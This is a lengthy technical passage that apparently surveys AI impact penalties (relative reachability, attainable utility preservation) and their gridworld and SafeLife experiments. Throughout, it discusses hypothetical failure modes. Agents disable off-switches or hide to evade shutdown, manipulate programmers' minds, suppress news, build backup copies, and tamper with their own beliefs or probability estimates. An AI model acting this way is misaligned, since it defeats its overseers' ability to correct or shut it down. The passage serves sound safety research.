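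They suggest drawing a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, and forbidding the agent to interfere with the effects of reaching the goal. The agent would then have to leave the lower death rate alone, because it follows from the cure, but could close the door, because having bought the food isn't what left it open. They leave tasks without a clear goal state as an open problem.

A designer who goes further and exempts everything that follows from the completed task from the penalty allows too much. If an AI must paint a car pink, people's surprise at the colour follows from the task. But if the AI uses paint made of self-replicating machines, the spread of the machines follows from the task too. People want to permit the surprise but not the spread, and it is hard to separate the two without specifying which consequences are bad, which an impact penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

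Offsetting comes from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues treat the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices, and find that the inaction baseline leads to offsetting whenever taking the vase off the belt incurs a penalty. This holds whether the penalty is for a changed position or a changed ability. If a cure lets people do more than they could have done without it, an agent penalised for that difference has a reason to take the new ability away.

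### Freezing

Offsetting reverses a change the AI has already made, but an AI might also prevent changes by taking control of whatever could cause them. It could build a weather-control system to stop its next action from changing the weather. It could alter its programmers' minds so that they act as they would have if it had done nothing. In the extreme case, it could spread through the galaxy to keep everything on the course it predicted for a world without it. The penalty, which was meant to limit the AI's effects, would then give it a reason to acquire enormous power.

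Whether an AI can lower its penalty by controlling the world depends on how the penalty compares the two worlds. Suppose yearly rainfall follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, and the penalty is the expected distance between the rainfall with the AI and the rainfall without it. If the AI leaves the rain alone and rainfall in the two worlds is independent, the two amounts differ by 11.3 millimetres on average. If the AI holds rainfall exactly at the average, the expected difference falls to 8.0 millimetres, which cuts the penalty by 29 per cent.

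Subtracting one forecast from the other reverses this. If the AI leaves the rain alone, the two forecasts match and the penalty is zero. If it fixes the rainfall at one value, a wide spread of possibilities becomes a near certainty, and the penalty, half the sum of the gaps between the two forecasts' probabilities, rises almost to 1. Comparing forecasts therefore penalises the AI for controlling variables that are uncertain in the baseline. One proposed defence is to fill the list with chaotic variables, so that an AI able to control them would incur a smaller penalty by doing nothing.

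But an AI can predict some of its effects quite well, and subtraction doesn't cancel those. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that the mere news that an AI had done something might spread and influence economic policy, philosophy and the later development of AI. An AI under an impact penalty has a reason to suppress such news. They conclude that there may be no safe weight for the penalty, because any act could have a large predictable impact. The AI would then do nothing or, at a lower weight, have a large impact.

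AI Impacts, a research organisation, doubts that even a very advanced AI could exploit chaotic systems to carry out a plot such as slightly changing a person's tone of voice to set off a chain of events that ends with dangerous factories. It argues that somewhere along the chain, chaos would make the next event unpredictable for any intelligence. This is a good argument against long, precise plans working, but a weaker one against an AI being able to freeze the world, since an AI that keeps measuring and correcting a system needs to predict only as far as the next correction.

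Critics have extended the worry about freezing, claiming that the way to minimise change is to kill everyone and then shut down, because living people would cause more change than anything else the AI might do. This is a strong objection to using the starting state as the baseline, but it doesn't apply to an inaction baseline if people are alive in the predicted world. Suppose killing everyone changes 50 variables at once, while people left alive would change 10 more each year. Measured from the starting state, killing everyone scores worse for the first five years and better afterwards. Measured from the inaction baseline, it is a huge departure that grows with time, because people in the predicted world go on with their lives.

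The same starting-state baseline would also cause trouble for a penalty on changes in ability, because people constantly gain and lose abilities as they learn, move house and grow old. An agent that must keep those abilities as they were at the start has a reason to stop people from doing these things. Under either meaning of impact, an AI that expects many tasks might also accept some impact now to reduce later penalties, for instance by persuading its programmers to give it easier jobs.

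### Two AIs that back each other up

An inaction baseline can also hide a large impact. Suppose two AIs have to paint 100 cars pink. They normally paint 50 each, but if either stops, the other paints all 100. Each AI compares the world in which it works with the world in which it does nothing. All the cars end up pink in both worlds, so each AI measures almost no impact, although together they have changed every car.

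A single AI could create this situation by building a backup. This may look harmless if building the backup takes little effort and the pair then does only what the AI would have done alone. But from then on, whatever either one does can be excused on the grounds that the other would have done it anyway.

Armstrong and Levinstein mention a more general risk that several low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist or what they produce. They call this a patch for one problem and would prefer a proof that no similar problems remain, because people who keep patching an idea stop when they run out of objections. The idea may still be unsafe at that point.

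Measuring change in what can be achieved has the same problem. If the world would be the same with or without the AI's action, the same things can be achieved either way, so the penalty is zero under both readings.

### A new world model

A distance defined for one world model may fail when that model is replaced, for example when a model of atoms gives way to one of quarks. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced system might choose new features because they help it predict better, in which case the designers would not control the model's level of detail.

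In the weighted count for the house, locking the study scored 20 and repainting ten walls scored 10. Suppose the robot learns to describe a wall's colour by how much light it reflects at each of 1,000 wavelengths. If each new variable gets the wall's weight of 1 and repainting changes them all, repainting the ten walls now scores 10,000 and locking the study still scores 20, although the house and the acts are the same as before. Someone could rescale the weights by hand in a model this small, but not in one with billions of variables that the system learned itself.

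Naiff and Goel connect this with model splintering, in which a concept that worked in one model stops applying cleanly in a better one. Similarly, a person who loses their faith may come to see private blasphemy as trivial rather than very serious. As a possible remedy, Naiff and Goel suggest teaching a system about impact from human ratings only after it has learned its world model, for instance by training a separate classifier without changing the model. The system might still learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, and this approach would offer no protection if the system later revised its model.

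The AI might also change its model on purpose. If it can make itself believe that its plan has little impact, it can carry out the plan without the penalty. Naiff and Goel compare this with reward tampering, where a system interferes with the process that calculates its reward. They think the incentive is stronger here, because a false belief about impact helps the AI pursue its goals in the real world as well as receive a good score.

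Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that an AI committed to low impact should aim for its future versions to have at least as little impact, so it should avoid such changes. They do not find this fully convincing. The AI calculates the penalty with its own probability estimates, and a careless design might define those estimates as whatever a particular box outputs. The AI could then modify the box. Their penalty is also not an ordinary utility function, and they expect an agent to try to change any goal that isn't one.

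This objection comes from the world model, not the baseline. A penalty on ability also needs a world model to predict what an agent could achieve, so false beliefs could make it fail too.

### Steady readings in a changed world

The last objection applies even if the model does not change. An AI could leave every variable on the list as it would have been and transform everything else. Yudkowsky sets a demanding standard, the Omni Test. Even if the AI suddenly gained perfect control over every particle in the universe, it should be unable to greatly influence the future without the measure registering a high impact.

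No finite list of coarse variables seems sufficient to detect every large change, because an AI with enough control could keep the listed variables on their expected course while rearranging whatever the list omits. Armstrong and Levinstein instead rely on the listed variables changing when an AI takes its first steps towards such control.

How well this works depends on when and how the AI reads the list. If the penalty compares the variables only at the end of the year, an AI could disturb them in March and restore them by December. Comparing them at every moment prevents this. Interference with the readings themselves is harder to prevent. If the signal on one wire represents the closing numbers of the Shanghai exchange, an AI may only have to control the wire, which is much easier than keeping the exchange steady while the economy around it changes.

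Naiff and Goel nevertheless think that growing power weakens a list of variables less than a penalty for lost reachability. The list at least constrains the state of the world, whatever the agent can do. An agent under a reachability penalty could make drastic changes without being penalized if it had become powerful enough to reach the old states again.

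## Impact as a change in what can be achieved

Repainting the walls changes ten of the house's twelve variables, but the robot can still go everywhere it could before. On the ability reading, the repainting has an impact only if it changes what some agent can achieve.

Researchers measure this with attainable utility, the expected score an agent would get on a given goal if it pursued that goal as well as it could from now on. The robot's attainable utility for reaching the garden is 0.81 even if its only task is to dust the hall. The penalties below all count only the agent's own abilities, which *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) calls its "own options", not those of the people around it.

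### Relative reachability

A simple way to penalise irreversible acts is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the expected value and the maximum runs over all policies. This is the attainable utility of a goal worth one point on arrival at y. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. If γ is 1, delay costs nothing, and reachability is the best chance the agent has of ever arriving.

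The unreachability penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state from the current one. Its serious flaw is that a single irreversible action puts the baseline out of reach and raises the penalty to its maximum of 1. An agent that has broken one vase can then break another ninety-nine without increasing the penalty.

Relative reachability solves this by looking at every state, not just the baseline:

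penalty = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over all of them. For each state s, the agent calculates how much harder s is to reach than it would have been under the baseline, and the penalty is the average of these losses. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty is larger. If a state has become easier to reach, the maximum sets its term to zero, so gains are not penalized and cannot offset losses elsewhere.

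The exact calculation requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other. A world with a million states has about a trillion such pairs. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the exact calculation is impractical beyond very small worlds, and they suggest using a set of representative states instead.

### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability has one goal for each state, but Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) allow any set of goals in *Conservative Agency*. They observe that designers often get a reward wrong, notice the mistake and correct it. The correction is useless if the agent has already broken the equipment it needs to do the job. They therefore want the agent to stay able to score well on the correct reward, even though nobody knows yet what it is. The abilities to pursue different goals often rise and fall together. For example, spilt paint hampers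 every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals may therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct one.

The designers supply N auxiliary goals, and the agent learns a Q-value for each. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the Q-value of action a in state s under goal i, and ∅ for doing nothing. Then

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

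and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the task reward and λ is the weight, which Armstrong and Levinstein called μ. The penalty adds up how far the action moves each attainable utility, up or down, compared with doing nothing for one step.

The penalty is divided by a scaling term because the size of a reward is arbitrary, as it is for Armstrong and Levinstein's utility functions. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten makes both PENALTY and SCALE ten times as large, so the ratio stays the same. This works only for a factor that all the goals share, so the designers still have to decide how much each goal counts. Adding a positive constant to every reward does change the ratio, because it raises SCALE but not PENALTY. Dividing by the penalty for some mild action, an alternative that Turner and colleagues mention, avoids this problem.

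Turner and colleagues argue for penalising gains as well as losses because an agent can gain by resisting correction. Suppose an agent predicts that its designers will switch it off if it does nothing. Once switched off, it could achieve almost nothing, so evading shutdown, for instance by hiding somewhere in the factory, raises nearly all its attainable utilities above the baseline. A penalty on losses alone would ignore this gain, but under a penalty on absolute change it counts as a very large effect. However, Krakovna and colleagues observe that penalising gains can also deter an agent from making changes people want.

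### The house with five goals

Suppose the robot has five auxiliary goals of the form "be in room r", one for each room. Each is worth one point on arrival, discounted by 0.9 a step. Suppose also that the robot chooses one of the four acts now and can only walk afterwards. We count steps from the end of the act, since every act takes the same time. If the robot waits, its attainable utilities are:

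| Hall | Kitchen | Garden | Study | Cellar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 | 3.61 |

Repainting changes none of the five numbers, so its penalty is zero. Locking the study lowers the study's number from 0.9 to 0, which gives a scaled AUP penalty of 0.9/3.61, or about 0.25. Taking the key raises the cellar's number from 0 to 0.9, so its AUP penalty is also about 0.25. Relative reachability, with the five rooms as its states, gives a penalty of 0.9/5, or 0.18, for locking the study and no penalty for taking the key.

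Repainting has no impact by this measure only because none of the goals mentions colour. If we describe a state by both the room and the colour scheme, there are ten states. If the robot waits, the five states with the original colours keep their total of 3.61 and the five with the new colours are out of reach. If it repaints, the two groups swap totals.

| Penalty | Wait | Repaint ten walls | Lock the study | Take the key |
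|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, five rooms | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Relative reachability, five rooms | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| AUP, ten room-and-colour states | 0 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Relative reachability, ten room-and-colour states | 0 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 |

Permanent paint is now the worst act under both penalties. Its AUP penalty is 2.00 because AUP counts both the five lost states and the five gained ones. Relative reachability, as Krakovna and colleagues define it, uses complete states, so it always penalises an irreversible change in anything the states describe, including things nobody cares about. Under the ability reading, designers therefore still have to choose variables, which they do when they choose the states or the auxiliary goals.

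### One family of penalties

Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and the attainable utility measure have the same form:

penalty = Σ wₓ f(Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(current))

Each x is a source of value, Vₓ is how much of it the agent can attain from a given state, wₓ is its weight, and f turns the difference in Vₓ into a penalty. For relative reachability, the sources are the states, each with weight 1/|S|, and f keeps losses and sets gains to zero. For AUP, the sources are the auxiliary goals, f is the absolute value, and each weight is 1 divided by the number of goals or, in the scaled version, 1/SCALE.

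These choices are independent. For example, a designer could count gains in reachability, or count only losses in attainable utility. This matters when interpreting the experiments, because an agent with relative reachability may fail where one with AUP succeeds only because they use a different f or baseline.

The weights can also encode human preferences. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning a weight for each state from human feedback, since people value access to some states far more than to others. Lindner and colleagues argue for something similar using the example of a chemical plant, where an AI system can choose between reactions that produce different waste. A penalty on the total mass of waste favours a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Auxiliary goals could distinguish the two, but somebody would have to write goals that reflect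 how bad each kind of waste is, which is close to the problem that impact penalties were meant to avoid.

Empowerment is a related measure outside this family. It is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and its future state, or roughly how much the agent's choices determine where it ends up. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment depends only on how many states the agent can reach. Suppose the robot locks the study and also takes the cellar key. It can still reach four rooms, so its empowerment stays at 2 bits. Relative reachability still counts the loss of the study, and AUP counts both changes, giving a penalty of 1.8/3.61, or 0.50. Krakovna and colleagues reject a penalty on lost empowerment because an agent could destroy one option and offset the loss by gaining another.

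### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a member of the family from a different idea. Side effects matter, they argue, because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. If it breaks the vase today, it can't put flowers in the vase tomorrow. They therefore give the agent an extra reward for being able to complete a future task that it doesn't yet know:

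extra reward = β D Σ F(i) Vᵢ(current)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i, Vᵢ is the attainable utility of that task, and β sets the weight given to future tasks. D is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that. Each task is to reach some goal state, and in the experiments every state is equally likely to be the goal. If the only possible task is to return to the starting state, this becomes the older idea of rewarding an agent for staying able to return there.

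This version has no baseline, and it gives the agent a reason to interfere. Suppose a world has two states and the agent starts in the first. Unless it acts to stay there, it moves to the second and can't come back. Staying keeps both states within reach. Krakovna and colleagues calculate that the extra reward favours staying whenever F(first) is greater than (1 − γ)F(second). With γ at 0.99, the agent interferes unless the second task is at least 100 times as likely as the first.

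The remedy is to imagine a second agent, which has done nothing so far and now attempts the same future task from the baseline state. The real agent is rewarded only once both agents have completed the task. If the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary agent needs n′, the reward is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. The real agent gets no extra reward for finishing first, and neither agent gets any reward for a task that the imaginary agent could never complete.

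The house example shows how this method relates to relative reachability. With five equally likely tasks, and leaving out β and D, waiting earns 3.61/5, or 0.722. Locking the study earns 0.542, and the difference of 0.18 equals the relative reachability penalty. Taking the key earns 0.902 without the baseline, which gives the agent a reason to take it. With the baseline, it earns 0.722, the same as waiting. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same incentives whenever each action has only one possible result.

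Krakovna and colleagues don't extend the proof to worlds that involve chance, and they explain why that case is hard. Suppose a person walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should not stop the person in that one case, and should not break the vase in the other nine. They would therefore compare the agent's world with the one that would otherwise have occurred with the same luck, but they don't see how to do this outside a simulation. This conflicts with the remedy for chaos, which is to compare probabilities averaged over luck. An agent that kept the person out and then broke the vase itself one time in ten would leave the probability of a broken vase unchanged, so a penalty based on averages would miss the substitution.

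### Experiments on baselines and measures

The first experiments used gridworlds, each designed to elicit one kind of mistake from the agent. Krakovna and colleagues combined three baselines with three deviation measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility) and tried each combination in three of these worlds. The sushi restaurant tests for interference, and the vase on a conveyor belt tests for offsetting. In the third world, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it aside. Even the longer route is technically irreversible, because the agent can push the box back but ends up on the wrong side of it.

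The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, with 20 random seeds for each combination. The table lists the worlds in which each combination failed. These results use discounted values and, for attainable utility, absolute changes.

| Baseline | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | box | sushi | sushi |
| Inaction | belt, box | belt | belt |
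| Stepwise inaction | box | none | none |

Most of the pattern follows from the definitions. Unreachability fails with the box whatever the baseline, because both routes incur the maximum penalty and the agent takes the shorter one. With the other two measures, the starting-state baseline leads to interference and the inaction baseline leads to offsetting. Unreachability passes the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the agent can't get back to that state whatever it does, so the penalty is constant and has no effect.

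Relative reachability also passed all three tests with the ordinary inaction baseline when Krakovna and colleagues removed the discounting and counted only losses. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the undiscounted version doesn't penalise it, and the agent has nothing to offset.

In another test, the agent could finish the task by disabling its off-switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. This result agrees with the argument for counting gains as well as losses.

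These results show how well each penalty can work with a well-chosen weight. For every penalty in every world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights and kept the one with the best performance score, which reflected what the designers really wanted and was hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a score for the real world could use it as the reward.

### The AUP gridworlds

Turner and colleagues changed one part of AUP at a time and tested each version in five gridworlds. In *Options*, the agent can wedge a crate in a corner. In *Damage*, it can bump into a person pacing across its path. In *Correction*, an off-switch ends the episode after two steps unless the agent disables it, and the best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and not reach the goal. In *Offset*, a vase sits on a conveyor belt. In *Interference*, a pallet is moving toward a person, and the agent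 should let it pass. Reaching the goal (or, in *Offset*, rescuing the vase) earned 1 point, and causing the side effect subtracted 2 points, a penalty the agent never observed.

Turner and colleagues generated each of the 30 auxiliary goals by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the goals contained no information about crates or people. The agents learned their Q-values over 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000. Most of the agents then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world.

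| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP with the starting state as baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP counting losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without a world model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
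| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Relative reachability appears to do worse than AUP, but it was tested with the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests too if it used the stepwise baseline and counted absolute changes. The experiment is therefore good evidence for those two design choices, but it isn't evidence that random goals work better than states.

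The starting-state result in *Correction* also differs from that of Krakovna and colleagues, whose agents all left the off-switch alone with this baseline. The weights may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues searched for the best weight, while Turner and colleagues fixed λ at 0.67 and report that their starting-state agent left the switch alone once λ was above 1.

The agent without a world model fails *Correction* because a Q-value assumes the best behaviour after the first action. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 with the experiment's γ of 0.996. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the best behaviour for this goal is then to disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference, 1, when it should be about 250. Something similar would happen in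 the house if the robot could still take the key after waiting. The cellar would be worth 0.81 under the baseline, and the penalty for taking the key now would be only about 0.02.

The planning agents avoid this by running both worlds forward with no further action before they compare Q-values. In one world, the agent is still on at step nine, and in the other it has been off for some time. Turner and colleagues compare the two worlds at a single later step, so they miss anything that happens after it, while Krakovna and colleagues use a formula that covers all later steps. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent can't plan a series of actions if its forecasts assume it will do nothing after the first one.

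Turner and colleagues also varied the number of random goals and the value of λ. In *Options*, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. They argue that if abilities were unrelated, it would take an enormous number of random goals to find one resembling "don't wedge the crate". Setting λ too low let side effects back in. When λ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal, because reaching it ended the episode and reduced every attainable utility to zero. The penalty then equalled SCALE, so the reward for finishing was 1 − λ, which is negative.

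They conclude that a designer could apparently start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues are less confident, because if only a narrow range of λ works well, a designer who lowers it in fixed steps may skip that range and go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

### Future tasks in gridworlds

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues compared the future-task reward with a reward for staying able to return to the start. They again used the sushi and box worlds, along with a world with a vase on the shortest path and two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent collects coins and can get two or three boxes stuck on the way. The Sokoban task requires irreversible actions because collecting a coin can't be undone. The numbers are averages per episode.

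| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck | Two-box Sokoban | Three-box Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline, estimated by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The return-to-start agent avoids the vase but behaves like the unpenalised one once its task requires something irreversible. Removing the baseline from the future-task reward brings interference back, as expected from the two-state example. The table has gaps because the exact calculation ran out of memory on three boxes. A small neural network that estimated the values could handle that world, but it lost some of the protection even at this scale, as its agent still got about one box in three stuck.

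### AUP in SafeLife

Results in gridworlds with a few dozen states don't show whether these penalties work in larger environments. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife as a harder test, and in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) they wrote that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells. SafeLife has billions of possible states, and a small disturbance can spread.

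Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. They let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what it observed into one number. They used that number as the auxiliary reward, without choosing it to mean anything. The agent spent a million steps learning the Q-values for this goal, then trained on its real task with the AUP penalty for another 3.9 million, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. They left out the SCALE term and averaged the penalty over the auxiliary goals, though here there was only one.

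The agent's task was either to build patterns of grey cells or to remove red cells. The grid also contained fragile green patterns, which did not affect the task reward. The side-effect score measured how much the green cells at the end differed from those that would have been there if the agent had done nothing. The comparison below is with an agent trained using the same standard algorithm (PPO) but without a penalty.

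| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

Turner and colleagues were surprised that the penalty could raise the task reward, and suspect that it happens to guide learning. AUP doesn't always raise the reward, which fell in one of the four tasks.

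They also tested an agent with a distance penalty, which counted how many cells differed from the starting state. This is the closest these experiments come to directly comparing the two meanings of impact. In the three tasks where nothing changes by itself, the distance agent did about as well as AUP or better on side effects, but earned less reward. It tended to avoid moving even a crate that it could have put back. In the task where new cells appear at random, it wandered around and usually earned no reward.

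The comparison wasn't quite fair to either side. The side-effect score is itself a distance between two arrangements of green cells, which favours a penalty on distance in a static world. The failure in the changing world may be due more to the starting-state baseline than to the use of distance, and no agent combined a distance with the inaction baseline. The results do support the claim that AUP is more lenient towards reversible acts. Turner and colleagues explain this by proving that if each of two states can be reached from the other in one step, their values differ by at most 1 for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1. By comparison, with the experiment's discount factor of 0.97, the largest possible difference between any two states is about 33.

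AUP's performance depended on the choice of auxiliary goal, even though the goals were random. When Turner and colleagues used a random combination of the picture's cells instead of the network's number, AUP almost halved side effects in the task with randomly appearing cells but did little to reduce them in the other tasks. One auxiliary goal worked well, but four or eight worked poorly. This was the reverse of the gridworld results, and they could not explain why. When λ was high enough, the agent stopped moving.

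The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the default settings left just over half of the side effects rather than 28 per cent, and results varied with the randomly generated levels. The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on. In some of the separate runs, which used a new level for every episode, AUP still caused fewer side effects than the unpenalised agent, although side effects generally increased with the number of levels.

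### Later work and open tests

Later researchers have reused parts of these methods. *Be Considerate* (2021) relates its objectives, which take other agents into account, to the future-task reward. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise inaction baseline but penalises only negative effects. The same choice led agents in the gridworlds to disable their off-switch.

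*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* identifies three limits of AUP: it needs the best attainable score for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. The paper's method keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers and adjusts λ as harm occurs. Its tests, which include language-model agents, are therefore evidence for the form of the penalty, not for attainable utility itself.

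According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of such agents when evaluating a finished system. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites relative reachability as a precedent for labelling an agent's actions by whether anyone can reverse them. This labelling also addresses lost states, but it doesn't use the relative reachability calculation.

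In 2020, Turner and colleagues listed conditions under which nobody had yet tested AUP. One was a world that the agent can only partly observe, where its Q-values depend on guesses about what it can't see. Others were worlds where no action amounts to doing nothing, and effects so far from the agent that they don't change its own attainable utilities.

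## Whether impact belongs to the world or to agents

The SafeLife experiments compared penalties, but they can't settle what a penalty ought to measure. Turner thinks that researchers who measured distances between worlds started from the wrong idea of impact. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* he had already blamed the phrase "effects on the world". He gave his reasons a year later, posting as TurnTrout (2019), in *Reframing Impact*, a series that starts by asking why some things seem like big deals to people. His argument has five steps:

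1. Some enormous changes to the world matter to nobody.
2. Some tiny changes matter a great deal.
3. A change in how well somebody can get what they want explains both.
4. Impact is therefore something that happens to agents, not to the world.
5. A measure meant to keep people safe should therefore track ability.

The first four steps are about what people mean by impact. Much of the disagreement is over whether the last step, which is about what designers should build, follows from them.

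### Unreachable stars and locked rooms

Turner gives the example of jumbling stars that will always be out of reach. Measured by how much matter moves and how far, this change would be far larger than anything people have done on Earth, but it would not affect anyone's life.

Turner's earlier *Worrying about the Vase* had tied impact to changes in what objects are, as when a vase becomes shards. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), he looked for small changes that matter and listed cases where that rule conflicted with his intuition. They include losing one's keys, being locked in a room, failing a critical college test, losing much of one's memory, going blind, and taking a pill that makes murder seem acceptable.

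Suppose the robot permanently bolts itself into the hall. Physically, this moves only a few bolts, but it reduces the robot's attainable utilities for the kitchen, the garden and the study from 0.9, 0.81 and 0.9 to zero. The scaled AUP penalty is therefore 2.61/3.61, or 0.72. Repainting changes ten variables but has a penalty of zero if the five room goals are the only ones used.

Turner accepts that something physical has to change before an event can have an impact, but he denies that the size of the physical change determines the size of the impact. He compares this to a calculator, whose output depends on the state of the world even though the calculation isn't about that state.

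Defining impact as a change in what an agent can achieve also meets the conditions Turner set in *Deducing Impact*. He required impact to depend on what somebody values and where they are, and to involve a comparison. A distance between predicted worlds can also involve a comparison, since it has a baseline, but it doesn't have to depend on who is affected.

### What happens when people change their picture of the world

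Turner also makes an argument based on ontologies, where an ontology is the set of things somebody takes the world to consist of, such as tables and people, or atoms. If our sense of impact depended directly on the details of the world, that dependence would either change with our ontology or stay the same. Turner thinks both possibilities conflict with experience.

If our sense of impact depended on knowing what things are made of, people who were confused about that would also be confused about impact. Turner asks readers to imagine having no idea what anything is made of and then receiving a $20,000 bonus. He predicts that the bonus would feel as big as it normally does.

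If the dependence stayed the same, people could lose their whole picture of the world and still keep their sense of impact. Turner recalls having such a crisis two years earlier and being unsure what was a big deal until it ended. The ability reading explains this, because a person who doubts that anything is worth wanting can't tell whether an event helps or hinders them.

This is thin evidence, since it consists of one man's memory and a prediction about how an imagined bonus would feel. It counts against a distance over particles, but not against a weighted distance over things people recognise. A commenter, jollybard, objected that concepts such as "cat" and "vase" don't become meaningless when an ontology changes, because people translate them into the new one. Turner replied that this was a big part of his point. But a distance over everyday variables, such as whether the study is open,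 would keep its meaning for the same reason. If its weights came from what people value, it would also become uncertain when they no longer knew what they valued.

Turner would answer that anyone who adds such weights has accepted his point. He describes measuring access to different states of the world, weighted by how much we care about each, as a more complicated version of his own theory. He argues that people want to preserve objects and places because of what those mean to them, but need no further reason to want to be able to get what they want.

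He is wary even of the term "side effect", because it assumes both a goal to which the effect is incidental and a way of dividing the world into separate effects. He kept vases out of the early posts in the series because he had come to see their popularity as a sign that people were thinking about impact in the wrong way.

### Impact on particular values and on almost any agent

*Reframing Impact* divides impact into two parts, using imaginary robots called Pebblehoarders, which care only about collections of pebbles. They would be devastated if every pebble on their planet turned into worthless obsidian, while people would hardly mind. News that humans were being tortured on a distant planet would horrify people but leave the Pebblehoarders indifferent. Turner uses the term value impact for impact that matters to agents with particular goals.

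By contrast, an asteroid that strikes Earth matters to a Pebblehoarder there as much as to a person, because a destroyed robot can't collect pebbles. Turner calls this objective impact, meaning impact that matters to almost any agent in that position. The exceptions are agents that consider every outcome equally good. Objective impact can be local, since finding $100 helps the finder with nearly any goal but doesn't help agents elsewhere.

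An event with mainly value impact changes an agent's attainable utility for a few goals, while an event with objective impact changes it for nearly all goals. The robot could have reached four rooms, and it loses access to one of them if it locks the study and to three if it bolts itself into the hall.

Readers asked whether an event would count as objective if it affected half of all possible agents, or a tenth. Turner answered that natural events affect either a very small or a very large share, so he didn't need an exact line. One reader's admission to a PhD programme at Berkeley seems to fall between the two. The reader didn't want the place for its own sake, and it wouldn't have helped every possible agent, but it gave access to friends and a chance to learn about AI alignment. Another reader pointed out that cash would be useless on a planet where people traded in pebbles, and Turner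 agreed that the importance of resources depends heavily on context. Objective impact therefore depends on surroundings, and the Berkeley case suggests that it is also a matter of degree.

The division helps explain what AUP can detect. With randomly chosen auxiliary goals, AUP is likely to detect an event that affects most goals, but may miss one that affects only a few. For example, torture on a distant planet could leave an AI's ability to pursue almost every random goal unchanged.

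### Taxi drivers and a vanished planet

Turner stated his definition in an earlier post of the series, *Attainable Utility Theory* (2019), where commenters looked for events that feel important without changing what anyone can achieve.

One commenter gave the example of a taxi driver whose passenger gives an address. The address determines everything the driver does next, but no address is better for the driver than another. The commenter thought a change in how we can get what we want should count as impact, even if we can get it just as well as before.

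Another commenter imagined an alien planet that contained exactly equal amounts of joy and suffering and was destroyed long ago. Nobody could have influenced it, and news of its destruction would change neither how good the world seems on balance nor what anyone should do. The commenter said it would still feel like a big deal.

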